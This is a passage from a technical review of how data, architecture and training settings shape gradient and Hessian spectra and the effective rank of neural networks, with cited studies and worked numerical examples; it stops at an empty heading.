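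A separate measurement on Mistral-7B agrees with this. Bell added a small amount of random noise to the state in all directions, which changed the predictions by 0.119 nats. Noise that avoided the 128 directions changed them by 0.114 nats. Avoiding those directions therefore removed about 4% of the effect, roughly what one would expect from avoiding 128 random directions out of 4,096. It would have removed nearly all of the effect if those directions accounted for 99% of the sensitivity.

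The swap test and the projections are therefore weak evidence about sensitivity in these models. Removing about 3% of the dimensions, chosen almost at random, would probably leave most predictions intact, while keeping only 3% would ruin them. In GPT-2 Small, keeping 128 random directions changed the predictions by 6.34 nats. The larger models need a control that removes 128 random directions for comparison. Bell's estimates of these models' effective rank, which count the directions needed for 95% of the squared gradient, are also all about 100, half the number of examples.

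TinyLlama, Phi-2 and Qwen2.5 give better evidence. With 2,000 examples, gradients without any preferred direction would have only about 20% of their squared length in the top 128 directions, well below the measured 58% to 67%. At least some of these directions are therefore likely to be real. Removing all 128 increased the loss by less than 0.03 nats. Bell ran the split-half check only on the three largest models, and advises using far more examples than the state has dimensions. Even the tests on these three models used too few examples by that standard.

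#### The contrast with GPT-2

In the GPT-2 models, removing the 128 directions did more damage than keeping only them. Part of this reversal comes from the choice of 128, which is 17% of GPT-2 Small's dimensions but only 3% of Mistral's. With 32 directions, or 4% of the total, GPT-2 Small follows the same order as the newer models. Removing them raises the loss by 2.28 nats, while keeping only them raises it by 5.18. The order changes somewhere between 64 and 128 directions.

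The number of directions does not fully explain the difference between the GPT-2 models and the newer ones, since a loss increase of 2.28 nats is still more than ten times the largest increase in any newer model. In GPT-2 XL, removing 128 directions, only 8% of the total, raises the loss by 7.01 nats. The concentration of the gradients does not explain the difference either, because TinyLlama and Phi-2 have almost the same share in the top 128 directions as the GPT-2 models.

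Bell attributes the contrast to changes in architecture and to longer training. These changes occur together across the models, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. The method of removal may also contribute. Setting a component to zero removes both its average value and its variation, and later layers may rely on the average even if it carries no information about the particular text. Replacing the component with its average would separate the effect of losing the variation from that of losing the average.

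## How the dataset shapes the spectrum

A gradient covariance is an average over a probe set, so its spectrum depends on which examples the set contains and how often each kind occurs. The number of classes, the brightness of the images and the frequency of common words can all produce large eigenvalues, sometimes even when the network's weights are random. A researcher needs to know how much of a spectrum the data would have produced without any training before treating it as a description of what the network has learned.

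### Class means and outliers

A classifier's Hessian usually has a few outlier eigenvalues, often about as many as there are classes, separated from a large bulk near zero. Researchers first noticed this in small networks. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (Papyan, 2020) found the same pattern in VGG11, an image classifier with 28 million parameters, and attributed it to the way gradients group by class.

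The analysis uses the Fisher matrix, which weights the loss gradient for every possible label by that label's predicted probability. With ten classes, a picture of a cat therefore has ten gradients: one for the label "cat", one for "dog" and so on. Papyan groups the gradients by the image's true class and the assumed label, and splits the Fisher matrix into four parts:

- the class means, which average the gradients of each true class over all the wrong labels
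- the cross-class means, which measure how the average for one pair, such as cats labelled "dog", differs from the class mean
- the within-class scatter, which measures how individual gradients differ from the average of their pair
- the average gradients for the correct labels, which are close to zero once training has converged.

For ten classes, the class means can account for at most 10 eigenvalues, the cross-class means for at most 80, and the scatter for thousands.

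A simple example shows why the class means stand out. Suppose a probe set has 1,000 examples in ten equal classes. Each gradient is the sum of a class mean of length 1 and an individual part of length 3, and all these vectors are perpendicular. The individual parts hold 90% of the total squared length, but it is spread over 1,000 directions and adds only 0.009 to each eigenvalue. Each class mean adds 0.1 to a single eigenvalue, because 100 examples share it. The spectrum therefore has ten eigenvalues of about 0.109 and 990 of about 0.009. Its entropy effective rank is about 850, far higher than the number of outliers, which is ten.

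The size of an outlier also depends on how common its class is. In this example, a class with 100 images has an eigenvalue 12 times that of the bulk. A class with only one image would have an eigenvalue of 0.010, which would be indistinguishable from the bulk.

Papyan tested the explanation by subtracting each part from the Fisher matrix and re-estimating the spectrum. The network was a VGG11 trained on 136 images per class from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Subtracting the class means removed the ten outliers, and subtracting the within-class scatter removed the main bulk. Subtracting the cross-class means removed a separate small group of eigenvalues. In the paper's general scheme, this group lies between the outliers and the bulk, but in this network it lay below the bulk.

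The same method showed that the Hessian's outlier eigenvalues come from the Fisher matrix. Most of the Hessian's bulk comes from the second derivatives of the outputs, which do not appear in any gradient covariance. The analysis covers only classification with balanced classes.

Ten outliers in a ten-class classifier's spectrum are poor evidence that the network has ten features, because it may use hundreds of features to tell the classes apart and still have ten outliers. The size of the outliers is more informative about learning than their number. When Papyan examined the activations of simpler networks layer by layer, the class means emerged from the bulk gradually with depth. The separation was much weaker near the input, so the network's layers produced it.

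### Outliers in untrained networks

Large outliers also appear in untrained networks. Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2018), in *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks*, calculated the Fisher spectrum of wide networks with random weights and squared-error loss. With M units per layer, the average eigenvalue is proportional to 1/M and the largest is proportional to M, so most eigenvalues are close to zero and a few are huge. Simulations with 100 random networks matched the theory.

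This calculation depends on the data only through the squared length of the inputs and the inner product between different inputs. Passing these two values through the layers gives the constants κ₁ and κ₂, which set each gradient's squared length and the inner product of two different gradients, as in the earlier example of a large outlier.

The formulas also predict how many outliers there are. With many examples and C outputs, the largest eigenvalue is about ακ₂M, where α depends on the relative widths of the layers. The average of the squared eigenvalues is about Cακ₂². The network has about αM² parameters, so the squared eigenvalues add up to C(ακ₂M)², exactly what C eigenvalues of the largest size would give. An untrained network with ten outputs should therefore have about ten outliers already. (With softmax, raising all the logits together has no effect on the Fisher matrix, so there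 should be nine.)

Before training, these outliers exist because each output has its own mean gradient. All examples get nearly the same score along any outlier direction, whatever their class. After training, the outliers follow the class means instead, so the scores differ between classes. The two cases can therefore be distinguished by their scores, but not by the number of outliers.

A linear model shows how the inputs can cause such an outlier. The gradient of its output with respect to the weights is the input, so its uncentred gradient covariance equals the uncentred covariance of the inputs. Suppose each image has 1,000 pixels, and each pixel varies independently around a mean of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25. The direction that brightens every pixel equally has an eigenvalue of about 250, and every other direction has one of about 0.06. The first direction accounts for 80%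 of the sum of the eigenvalues, solely because the mean pixel value is not zero.

Subtracting the mean image from the inputs removes their shared component, which is enough for a linear model but not for a deeper one. Many networks use ReLU units, which set negative inputs to zero and leave positive inputs unchanged, so their activations have a positive mean even if the inputs do not. According to the equations of Karakida and colleagues, two perpendicular inputs produce activations with a cosine similarity of 1/π, or about 0.32, after one wide layer of random ReLU units without biases. The shared component therefore comes back inside the network, and removing it requires centring the gradients.

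### Input variance and word frequency

Even centred data usually vary more in some directions than in others. In *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them*, Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar (2025) studied how this affects the gradient for the first layer of weights in a two-layer network. They analysed the average loss gradient, a single matrix, rather than the covariance of gradients across examples. Their inputs vary randomly in all directions, with extra variance along one.

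The gradient is often close to the sum of two rank-one matrices. One points along the average of the inputs weighted by the prediction errors, so it depends on what the network still has to learn. The other points along the input direction with extra variance.

The balance between the two depends on how large the extra variance is. In simulations with 750 examples in 1,000 dimensions, the gradient had one outlier, due to the errors, when the special direction had about 6 times the variance of the others, and two outliers when it had about 144 times the variance. In the theory, the data direction dominates when the variance is even larger, so the gradient's leading direction can be the one in which the inputs vary most, even if the target does not depend on it. The error term is also weaker with ReLU units than with smoother activation functions.

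In language data, some of this unevenness comes from word frequency. By Zipf's law, the frequency of the kth most common word is roughly proportional to k^(−α), with α somewhat above 1. Huang, Fang and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* that if embeddings, the vectors that represent words, are nearly perpendicular, the kth eigenvalue of their covariance also falls as k^(−α). It follows that when a layer takes these embeddings as inputs, the kth singular value of its weight gradient is at most a constant times k^(−α/2).

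Word counts thus bound the spectrum above by a power law, whatever the model does with the words. For α = 1.3 and 10,000 perpendicular embeddings, word counts alone would give the input covariance an entropy effective rank of about 70. The power law is only an upper bound for the gradient, so the errors that reach the layer could still make the gradient spectrum steeper.

### Shortcuts as leading directions

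A leading direction can also correspond to a shortcut, a real property of the data that the network should not rely on. In the training set of Waterbirds, a standard test of this problem, 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of water and 95% of the landbirds in front of land. A network can do well on these pictures by using the background, but it then fails on landbirds in front of water.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, define a feature as an eigenfunction of the neural tangent kernel, which is an eigenvector extended to all possible inputs. For a linear network whose data form several clusters, they derive the eigenvalues exactly. If the centres of the clusters are perpendicular, the eigenvalue for cluster k is

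λₖ = (average variance within clusters) + πₖ|μₖ|²,

where πₖ is the cluster's share of the data and μₖ is its centre. A cluster that contains more of the examples, or lies further from the origin, has a larger eigenvalue. When most of the training data share a shortcut, they form large clusters, so the shortcut rises to the top of the spectrum.

The effect can be calculated by hand for a linear network with two inputs. The background input is 3 for water and −3 for land, and the bird input is 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. The background values are larger because the background fills more of the picture. If the two kinds of bird are equally common and the background matches the bird in 95% of the pictures, the gradient covariance has 9 and 1 on the diagonal and 2.7 off the diagonal. The leading direction holds 98% of the variance and weights the background by 0.96 and the bird by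 0.29. A landbird on water scores about 2.6 along this direction, close to the 3.2 for a waterbird on water.

On this probe set, the sign of the score matches the bird's species 95% of the time, so a researcher who compared the direction with species labels would conclude that it represents species. On a probe set in which backgrounds and birds are independent, the match rate would drop to 50%.

Lim and colleagues looked for the same effect in nonlinear networks. For each eigenvector, they mapped the parts of an image that affected its contribution to the output of a small convolutional network. For Waterbirds, the leading eigenvectors' contributions depended mostly on the background. For photographs of faces labelled by hair colour, they depended mostly on the edges of the face or the background instead of the hair. For handwritten digits with a small patch in the corner that revealed the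 label, they depended mostly on the patch.

They also measured how well a vector of labels g, with one entry of 1 or −1 per example, aligns with the leading eigenvectors of the empirical kernel K. Their measure is gᵀKg divided by the squared length of g and the overall size of K. In a pretrained ResNet-18 fine-tuned on Waterbirds or the faces, the shortcut labels aligned better than the true labels. On the patched digits, the alignment rose as they enlarged the patch from one pixel to 7 × 7, so a cue's place in the spectrum depends partly on how much of the input it fills.

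For the comparison on real photographs, Lim and colleagues chose the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's own predictions on test images and finding a rule that matched them. This makes it less surprising that the kernel aligns with those labels. The result supports the view that leading directions reflect what the network relies on, but it does not show that they would reveal an unknown shortcut. Lim and colleagues also report that their measure may miss a shortcut when a stronger one is present.

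### Wrong labels raise effective rank

As described earlier, Bathula and Joshi found that wrong labels raised the peak effective rank of final-layer loss gradients, and that the effective rank fell again once the networks had fitted those labels. This suggests that effective rank does not count useful features, because corrupting the labels should not add any. The researchers trained ResNet-18s on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images and computed the gradients on 4,096 of these. The table shows the peak for different shares of random wrong labels, averaged over three runs.

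| Share of wrong labels | Peak effective rank |
|---|---|
| 0% | 28.9 |
| 20% | 62.7 |
| 30% | 70.4 |
| 40% | 79.0 |
| 50% | 87.9 |
| 60% | 97.1 |

A network trained with 60% wrong labels has less reliable information about the classes than one trained on clean labels. Its higher effective rank came from noise it was memorising.

Papyan's grouping suggests one way to picture the rise. The gradient for a cat image labelled "truck" normally enters the Fisher matrix with very little weight, because the network gives that label a low probability. If the training label is "truck", the gradient enters the loss-gradient covariance at full weight. Ten classes give 90 pairs of a true class and a wrong label. If all images of a class had the same final-layer activations, the gradients could span at most 90 dimensions (ten activation vectors times nine independent error directions). The peaks of 88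 and 97 are close to this limit, perhaps by coincidence. The higher peak exceeds it, so differences between images of the same class must also contribute.

The effective rank also depended on which examples Bathula and Joshi used to measure it, even within the same network. They computed it separately for the correctly and wrongly labelled images, and at most noise levels the ratio between the two values peaked at about 2 during training.

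Researchers measured each image's contribution to the effective rank by removing that image and recomputing the rank. When half of the labels were wrong, 95 of the 100 images that contributed most in ResNet-18 were mislabeled. The number was similar for a smaller convolutional network (96) and for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes (92). It was much lower for a vision transformer (69), but still above the 50 expected by chance.

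Wrongly labelled images that the network had already memorised contributed a lot, while correctly labelled images with a high loss contributed almost nothing on average, so difficult images do not seem to explain the result. The large contribution from memorised images is somewhat surprising because their loss gradients are small. Each gradient presumably points in a direction that few other images share, and the entropy definition of effective rank is very sensitive to weak new directions.

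The effective rank depends on the pattern of label errors as well as their number. Bathula and Joshi repeated the experiment with labels from human annotators, about 40% of which were wrong. The effective rank peaked at 59, compared with 79 for 40% random errors, probably because people confuse similar classes, such as cats and dogs, so their mistakes involve fewer pairs of classes.

All of this evidence comes from small images and the final layer alone, and the probe images were part of the training set. An image's effect on the rank is also worse than simpler measures for finding wrong labels. In one run of the smaller network, it separated wrong from correct labels with an AUROC of 0.64, compared with 0.84 for the loss.

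Quantization can also raise the rank. It stores a network's numbers with very few bits, such as four, to save memory and time. The rounding adds noise in all directions, which hides the small singular values and flattens the spectrum. Huang and colleagues prove that this increases the stable rank of embeddings and weight gradients, and they describe the increase as a loss of the model's ability to make fine distinctions.

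### Highly rated text and effective rank

A study of language models appears to find the opposite. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training*, compared training examples that automatic methods rate as high or low in quality. Each example consists of an instruction and a response. From a dataset called WizardLM, they took the 200 examples with the highest score and the 200 with the lowest under each of four rating methods:

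- IFD, which measures how little the instruction helps a model predict the response
- InsTag, which counts the topics and intentions that a language model finds in the instruction
- a difficulty rating by GPT-4o
- the score of a reward model, which predicts how helpful people would find the response.

They then computed loss gradients for the attention layers of Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The table gives the average effective rank for the key and output projection matrices in those layers.

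| Rating method | Key, high-rated | Key, low-rated | Output, high-rated | Output, low-rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFD | 88.5 | 14.2 | 165.2 | 12.5 |
| InsTag | 95.6 | 19.9 | 180.5 | 22.3 |
| Difficulty | 91.5 | 18.5 | 167.8 | 20.7 |
| Reward | 91.5 | 35.6 | 166.8 | 41.4 |

Examples of mathematical reasoning had even higher effective ranks. A set of hard problems had an effective rank of 138.8 for the key projection and 509.9 for the output projection, compared with 106.1 and 263.1 for a set of easier ones. Li and colleagues conclude that better data produce updates that move the parameters in more directions.

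#### The effect of length

These are effective ranks of gradient matrices, not of a covariance across examples. The gradient of a weight matrix is a sum over the tokens of a text. Each token contributes a rank-one outer product of the layer's input activations and the error signal at its output, so the gradient's rank cannot exceed the number of tokens. If the tokens' contributions were equal in size and perpendicular to one another, the effective rank would equal the number of tokens, whatever the text was about.

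The limit is stricter in the model's last attention layer. The loss covers only the response, so the output projection in that layer receives an error signal only at positions that predict a response token. If the response has 12 tokens, the projection's gradient has a rank of at most 12. In earlier layers, the instruction tokens also contribute to the gradient because later tokens attend to them.

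Length could account for much of the difference. Li and colleagues selected their examples by score alone and do not describe matching them by length. Complex instructions probably get longer answers than simple ones, and the reasoning examples contain long written-out solutions. Li and colleagues divide each loss by the length of the response, but this only rescales the gradient, which does not change its effective rank. Wang and colleagues had earlier found a modest correlation between gradient rank and input length.

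Under IFD, all four attention matrices had nearly the same effective rank for the low-rated examples, between 12.5 and 14.2, while the values for the high-rated examples ranged from 88.5 to 165.2. The close agreement in the low-rated group may be because those examples contain few tokens, which would limit all four matrices in the same way.

Length probably does not explain all of the study's results. The sum of the singular values was also much smaller for high-rated examples, at 1.3 compared with 6.1 for the key projection under IFD. If token gradients were equal in size and perpendicular, averaging them over the response would make this sum independent of length. The gradients of individual tokens must therefore have been smaller in the high-rated responses, or have partly cancelled. Smaller gradients would fit with text the model already predicts well.

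#### Differences between examples and within them

The two studies measure different kinds of variation, so they do not contradict each other. Bathula and Joshi measure how gradients differ from one example to another, while Li and colleagues measure how many independent patterns a gradient matrix contains.

One measure can be high while the other is low. Suppose a dataset consists of 200 copies of one long text. The gradient matrix of that text may have an effective rank in the hundreds, but the centred covariance across the copies is zero. If the dataset instead consists of 200 different one-word responses, each gradient matrix for the last layer's output projection has rank one, but the covariance across the responses could have an effective rank of nearly 200.

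The kind of bad data also differs between the studies. Random wrong labels make the errors on similar images more varied, which adds gradient directions across examples. A short or simple response limits the variety within its own gradient. Neither result supports using effective rank as a general measure of data quality or of how much a network has learned.

### Controls for the effect of the data

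Each of these influences suggests a control, and most of the controls are cheap compared with training the network.

#### An untrained network

The simplest control is to compute the spectrum on the same examples and architecture but with random weights, preferably from several random initializations. Structure that appears there comes from the data and the architecture. In Lin's modular addition network, the cliff was already present before training, which changed how it was interpreted.

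A trained and an untrained classifier can both have ten outliers for different reasons, so comparing the number of outliers or the effective rank is not enough. The comparison should also include each example's scores on the leading eigenvectors. Parameter directions are less useful because separately initialised networks can compute the same function with different weights.

#### Shuffled labels

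Shuffling the probe set's labels while keeping the trained network fixed changes the loss-gradient covariance, but not the output gradients or the Fisher matrix, which do not use those labels. The size of the change shows how much of the covariance spectrum depends on the match between examples and labels.

Retraining the network on shuffled labels takes more compute but is more informative. The inputs no longer predict the labels, so the network can fit its training data only by memorising it. If the same groups of examples still separate along the leading directions, those directions reflect similarities between the inputs, or the format of the outputs, rather than the relationship the original network learned. Effective rank rises and falls sharply as a network memorises, so it should be compared at the same stage of training.

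#### A changed probe set

Changing the mix of examples tests whether a direction represents the property its label suggests. For Waterbirds, a researcher can use a set in which each type of bird is equally likely to appear on either background, and score the new pictures along the original direction. If the scores follow the background instead of the bird, the direction represents the shortcut.

The researcher can also recompute the whole spectrum on the new set to see which eigenvalues depend on how common a type of example is. If an outlier belongs to a class, it should shrink as that class becomes rarer and disappear when the class is left out. Making rare classes or words more common may reveal directions that were hidden in the bulk, even though the network is the same.

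#### Matched lengths

When groups of text examples are compared, they should have similar distributions of instruction length and of response length. One way is to pair each high-rated example with a low-rated one of similar length. Another is to truncate all responses to the same number of tokens, though this changes their content, and truncating them to very few tokens would force every effective rank to be low.

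When each row of the gradient matrix is the gradient of a whole text, long texts also tend to count for less in the covariance. Their loss is averaged over many tokens, whose gradients partly cancel, so the overall gradient tends to be smaller. Scaling every gradient to the same norm removes this difference in weight, but it also removes any real difference in how sensitive the model is to each text.

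## How architecture, parametrization and training settings shape the spectrum

Two networks that compute the same function can have different gradient spectra on the same probe set. The effective rank of parameter gradients therefore depends both on the function and on how the network's weights implement it.

### Rescaling weights without changing the function

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and four weights, whose output is

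f = a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂.

Suppose the inputs are independent, with mean zero and variance one. The gradient with respect to (a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂) is (b₁x₁, a₁x₁, b₂x₂, a₂x₂). The first two entries are multiples of x₁, so they give the covariance one non-zero eigenvalue, a₁² + b₁². The other two give a₂² + b₂².

If all four weights are 1, the output is x₁ + x₂, both eigenvalues are 2 and the effective rank is 2. Changing a₁ to 3 and b₁ to 1/3 keeps their product at 1, so the output is the same for every input, but the eigenvalues become 9.11 and 2 and the effective rank falls to 1.60. With a₁ = 10 and b₁ = 0.1, the effective rank is 1.10.

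Rescaling can also change which direction has the largest eigenvalue. Let the output be x₁ + 0.01x₂, so that x₂ has little effect. When the two weights on each path are equal, the eigenvalues are 2 and 0.02. Rescaling the second path to a₂ = 10 and b₂ = 0.001 leaves the output unchanged but raises the second eigenvalue to 100, so the leading direction now corresponds to x₂.

Every version has two non-zero eigenvalues, because rescaling multiplies each gradient entry by a non-zero constant, which cannot create or remove a linear dependence. Rescaling therefore preserves ordinary rank but not effective rank, although ordinary rank is less useful for measured gradients.

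Multiplying a hidden ReLU unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number does not change the network's output. In 2017, Dinh and colleagues used this fact to challenge the idea that networks generalise better at flat minima, where the loss has low curvature. They showed that such rescaling can change many measures of flatness arbitrarily, as *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) recounts. *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) adds that the same rescaling can give a small non-zero gradient any size and direction.

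Training favours some of these equivalent settings over others. In a two-layer model that Liu and colleagues analyse, gradient descent with very small steps keeps a² − b² constant, so any initial imbalance between the weights a and b persists. Weight decay reduces the imbalance, because a² + b² is smallest for a given product ab when the two weights are equal in size. The problem therefore affects networks trained with the same initialization and weight decay less than the algebra suggests, and affects networks from different training recipes more.

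### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to multiply each layer's Hessian eigenvalues by the squared length of that layer's weights, which cancels the effect of rescaling whole layers. But *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* notes that rescaling single neurons still changes the corrected eigenvalues. In the example with a₁ = 3, the gradients for the two output weights have eigenvalues 1/9 and 1, which give an effective rank of 1.38 instead of 2. Multiplying both eigenvalues by the same factor leaves the effective rank at 1.38.

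*A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) measures flatness for each neuron as wᵀHw, where w holds the neuron's weights and H is the Hessian for those weights. The equivalent for gradients is to multiply each gradient entry by its parameter. Since a₁ × ∂f/∂a₁ = a₁b₁x₁ is the same however the product a₁b₁ is split between the two weights, both versions of the network then have eigenvalues 2 and 2.

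Multiplying by the weights also helps in the earlier example with output w₁h₁ + w₂h₂, w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 3. It changes the gradient covariance from diag(100, 1) to diag(0, 9), which reflects the actual importance of the two activations. However, a weight of zero drops out completely, so the spectrum describes proportional changes to existing weights and misses what a new connection could do. The method also does not cover every symmetry. In a transformer, the value and output projections of an attention head usually act only through their product, so inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between them leaves the output unchanged. The method does not account for this symmetry because it mixes weights instead of scaling them.

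Changing a parameter's units can also change the effective rank. If ψ = 2θ₁ replaces θ₁ in the example with four gradients, the derivatives with respect to ψ are half as large, so the covariance becomes diag(0.5, 0.5, 0) and the effective rank rises from 1.65 to 2. Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, explain that such inconsistencies come from leaving out the metric, the matrix M that defines the squared length of a step δ as δᵀMδ. They replace the Hessian H with M⁻¹H, whose eigenvalues at a minimum are the same in all coordinates. Multiplying the covariance C by M⁻¹ also works here. In the new units M is diag(¼, 1, 1), so M⁻¹C is diag(2, 0.5, 0), as it was before the change.

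But any positive-definite matrix can serve as the metric, so the metric is itself a choice. Kristiadi and colleagues also leave symmetries to future work. The two versions of the four-weight network are different points in the same space, and with the ordinary metric they still have effective ranks of 2 and 1.60. For squared error, using the Fisher matrix as the metric, which looks less arbitrary, would reduce effective rank to ordinary rank. The Fisher matrix is then the output-gradient covariance, so every non-zero eigenvalue of M⁻¹C would be 1 (with a pseudo-inverse, since the Fisher is singular in overparametrized networks).

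Gradients with respect to the input avoid this problem because they depend only on the function. Here the input gradient is (1, 1) in both versions. However, the AGOP measures something different from the covariance of parameter gradients. Its effective rank is 1 because the output depends only on the sum x₁ + x₂, whereas the parameter gradients span two directions because the weights can change the two coefficients separately.

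### Depth and width

Depth can change the effective rank even when the weights are balanced. Suppose a linear network multiplies x₁ by 4 and x₂ by 1, passing each through its own chain of L equal weights. The derivative of the output with respect to each weight is 4^((L−1)/L) x₁ in the first chain and x₂ in the second. Summing the squares of the L derivatives in each chain gives eigenvalues of L × 4^(2(L−1)/L) and L.

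| Layers | Ratio of the eigenvalues | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.65 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 1.49 |
| 10 | 12.1 | 1.31 |
| Limit of many layers | 16 | 1.25 |

With one layer, the spectrum reflects only the inputs. With more layers, the ratio approaches the squared ratio of the coefficients, so the spectrum reflects more of what the function does. A deeper network with a lower effective rank has not necessarily learned fewer things.

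For fully connected linear networks, Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann (2021), in *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps*, derive the exact ordinary rank of the Gauss-Newton matrix:

rank = q(r + K − q).

Here r is the number of dimensions the inputs span, K is the number of outputs, and q is the smallest of r, K and the hidden widths. The formula assumes that every weight matrix has the highest rank its shape allows, which is almost always true at initialization. The formula also holds for the Fisher matrix and the neural tangent kernel.

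One test network had 64 inputs, hidden layers of 50, 20, 20 and 20 units, and ten outputs. If the inputs span all 64 dimensions, the rank is 10 × (64 + 10 − 10) = 640, out of 5,200 weights. Adding or widening hidden layers would leave it at 640, while narrowing one hidden layer to five units would lower it to 345. These values equal the number of free parameters in a 10 × 64 matrix of rank 10 and of rank 5, respectively, so the rank counts the ways the overall linear map can change.

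The Hessian has a higher rank before training, when its error-weighted part is still large. The rank of that part grows with the sum of the hidden widths, and Singh and colleagues' formula gives a total rank of 2,440 for the same network. As the errors vanish, the total falls towards 640. The Hessians of a narrow and a wide network would therefore differ in rank early in training, but this difference would disappear once both networks fit the data perfectly.

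Nonlinear networks have many tiny eigenvalues that are not exactly zero. When Singh and colleagues ignored these, the formulas for linear networks predicted the number of remaining eigenvalues well for small tanh and ReLU networks. The provable result is much weaker and guarantees only one zero eigenvalue of the Gauss-Newton matrix per active hidden unit in a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Rescaling alone would give this number, since each unit has one direction in which its incoming weights grow and its outgoing weights shrink without changing the output.

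Rank also does not measure how uneven the eigenvalues are in size. In the random networks that Karakida and colleagues analysed, they become more uneven as width increases.

### Normalization, residual connections and learning rate

Batch normalization subtracts each unit's mean over a batch of examples and divides by its standard deviation. In *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (2019), Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao added batch normalization to image classifiers that lacked it and removed it from those that had it. The Hessian's outlier eigenvalues grew much larger relative to the rest of the spectrum without batch normalization than with it.

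The gradient covariance changed in the same way. In a ResNet-32 without batch normalization, almost 99% of the squared gradient lay in the top few directions after 9,000 steps, and normalization reduced this concentration substantially. Ghorbani and colleagues used uncentred gradients of whole batches, which give extra weight to the mean gradient, so the 99% is probably higher than it would be for per-example gradients.

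Papyan attributes the effect to subtracting the mean activation, which shrinks the class means and so moves the outliers back towards the bulk without removing the class information. *Dissecting Hessian* (2020) supports this with measurements of the inputs to each layer. The uncentred covariance of these inputs is usually close to rank one because the mean dominates it, but not in networks with batch normalization, where a few large eigenvalues remain.

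Normalization can raise the effective rank substantially. If a layer receives 100 independent activations, each with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, their uncentred covariance has an effective rank of about 4 before normalization and 100 after it. The effective rank of the gradient covariance for a single output unit's weights would rise by the same amount if the error signal had constant size, even though the information in the activations is unchanged.

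Batch normalization also makes a per-example gradient harder to define, because the output for one image depends on the others in its batch. Ghorbani and colleagues compared two versions of a ResNet-32, one using batch statistics and the other using full-dataset statistics. The largest Hessian eigenvalue was about the same in both, but only the full-dataset version had strong outliers. A trained network normally uses stored statistics to make predictions, so the measured spectrum may depend on whether the network is in training or prediction mode.

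These results do not carry over directly to language models, most of which normalize each token's activations separately and never subtract a mean over the dataset. With either kind of normalization, if the layer cancels the scale of the weights before it, doubling those weights leaves the output unchanged and halves their gradients. If two layers each contributed an eigenvalue of 1, doubling one layer's weights in this way would reduce its eigenvalue to 0.25 and the network's effective rank from 2 to 1.65.

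Ghorbani and colleagues also found that removing residual connections, which let activations skip layers, shrank all of the Hessian's eigenvalues, while lowering the learning rate shrank the large ones. Shrinking every eigenvalue by the same factor would not change effective rank, but shrinking only the large ones would usually raise it. Comparing checkpoints from before and after a learning-rate drop is therefore a poor basis for a claim about features.

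### Sensitivity at different layers of a language model

*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on steering language models, measures how the spectrum changes with the layer where the gradient is taken. It computes the Fisher matrix with respect to the activations at a single position, separately for each of 100 contexts. The table gives the entropy effective rank in GPT-2 Small (12 layers, 768 dimensions).

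| Layer | Median effective rank | Range of the middle half of contexts | Median as a share of 768 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18.2 | 14.0–25.4 | 2.4% |
| 6 | 28.6 | 20.7–41.7 | 3.7% |
| 9 | 116.5 | 39.3–151.5 | 15.2% |
| 11 | 131.0 | 51.7–154.3 | 17.1% |

Fewer directions tend to dominate the effect of a change to a layer's activations when that layer is further from the output. If A is the matrix of derivatives of one layer's activations with respect to the previous layer's, and F is the later layer's Fisher matrix, then the earlier layer's Fisher matrix is AᵀFA. Each step back therefore applies another such matrix, which stretches some directions more than others. This can concentrate the spectrum further, but it doesn't have to, because the stretching in one layer can undo that in another.

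Each matrix describes one context, and different contexts can have different sensitive directions, as Quemy's results suggested. An average over contexts could have a much higher effective rank, so these matrices don't show that layer 3 represents fewer features than layer 11. Comparing layers is still fairer than comparing models, because GPT-2's residual connections add every layer's output to the same running vector, which gives the layers a common set of coordinates.

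For two models with 8 billion parameters, Wang, Zhao and colleagues report median effective ranks between 3.2 and 6.1, or about 0.1% of 4,096 dimensions. The full calculation required too much computation, so they kept only 50 components, which capped the effective rank at 50. The values at layers 9 and 11 of GPT-2 Small are above that cap, so the same method could not have produced them.

The concentration within the 50 components is probably real. Eigenvalues proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on would have given about 25. But effective rank is sensitive to the missing tail. If the other 4,046 directions held 10% of the total variance, spread evenly, a value of 4.5 would rise to about 12. The trend with depth is also less clear than in GPT-2 Small. The median rose steadily in Qwen3-8B, from 3.2 at layer 6 to 6.1 at layer 27, while in Llama-3-8B it was highest at the middle of the three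 layers tested. (GPT-2 models also differed from newer ones when Bell removed their sensitive directions.)

### Training settings in models of 12 to 48 layers

Liu and colleagues varied the architecture and batch size of language models with 12, 36 and 48 layers and up to 3.57 billion parameters. Their gradient spectra cover a single weight matrix and support different conclusions from their activation spectra. The study's best-known results concern only the activations.

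#### What the activation spectra showed

Liu and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each batch size and compared the models at the same loss. The activation spectra still differed systematically with batch size. The differences appeared with both the Adam and Muon optimizers but were larger with Muon, which gives every singular direction of an update the same size.

Batch sizes that gave the spectrum a flatter tail early in training also needed fewer tokens to reach the target loss. The average rank correlation was 0.97 within each family of 12-layer models and 0.95 in the larger ones. Each family has at most six batch sizes, and with only four, a perfect ranking would arise by chance one time in 24. The consistency across families is therefore more convincing than any single correlation. In the 36-layer models, the correlation was weak or had inconsistent signs in early and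 middle layers.

None of this establishes that the effective rank of gradients varies with batch size at equal loss, or that it predicts efficiency.

#### What the gradient spectra showed

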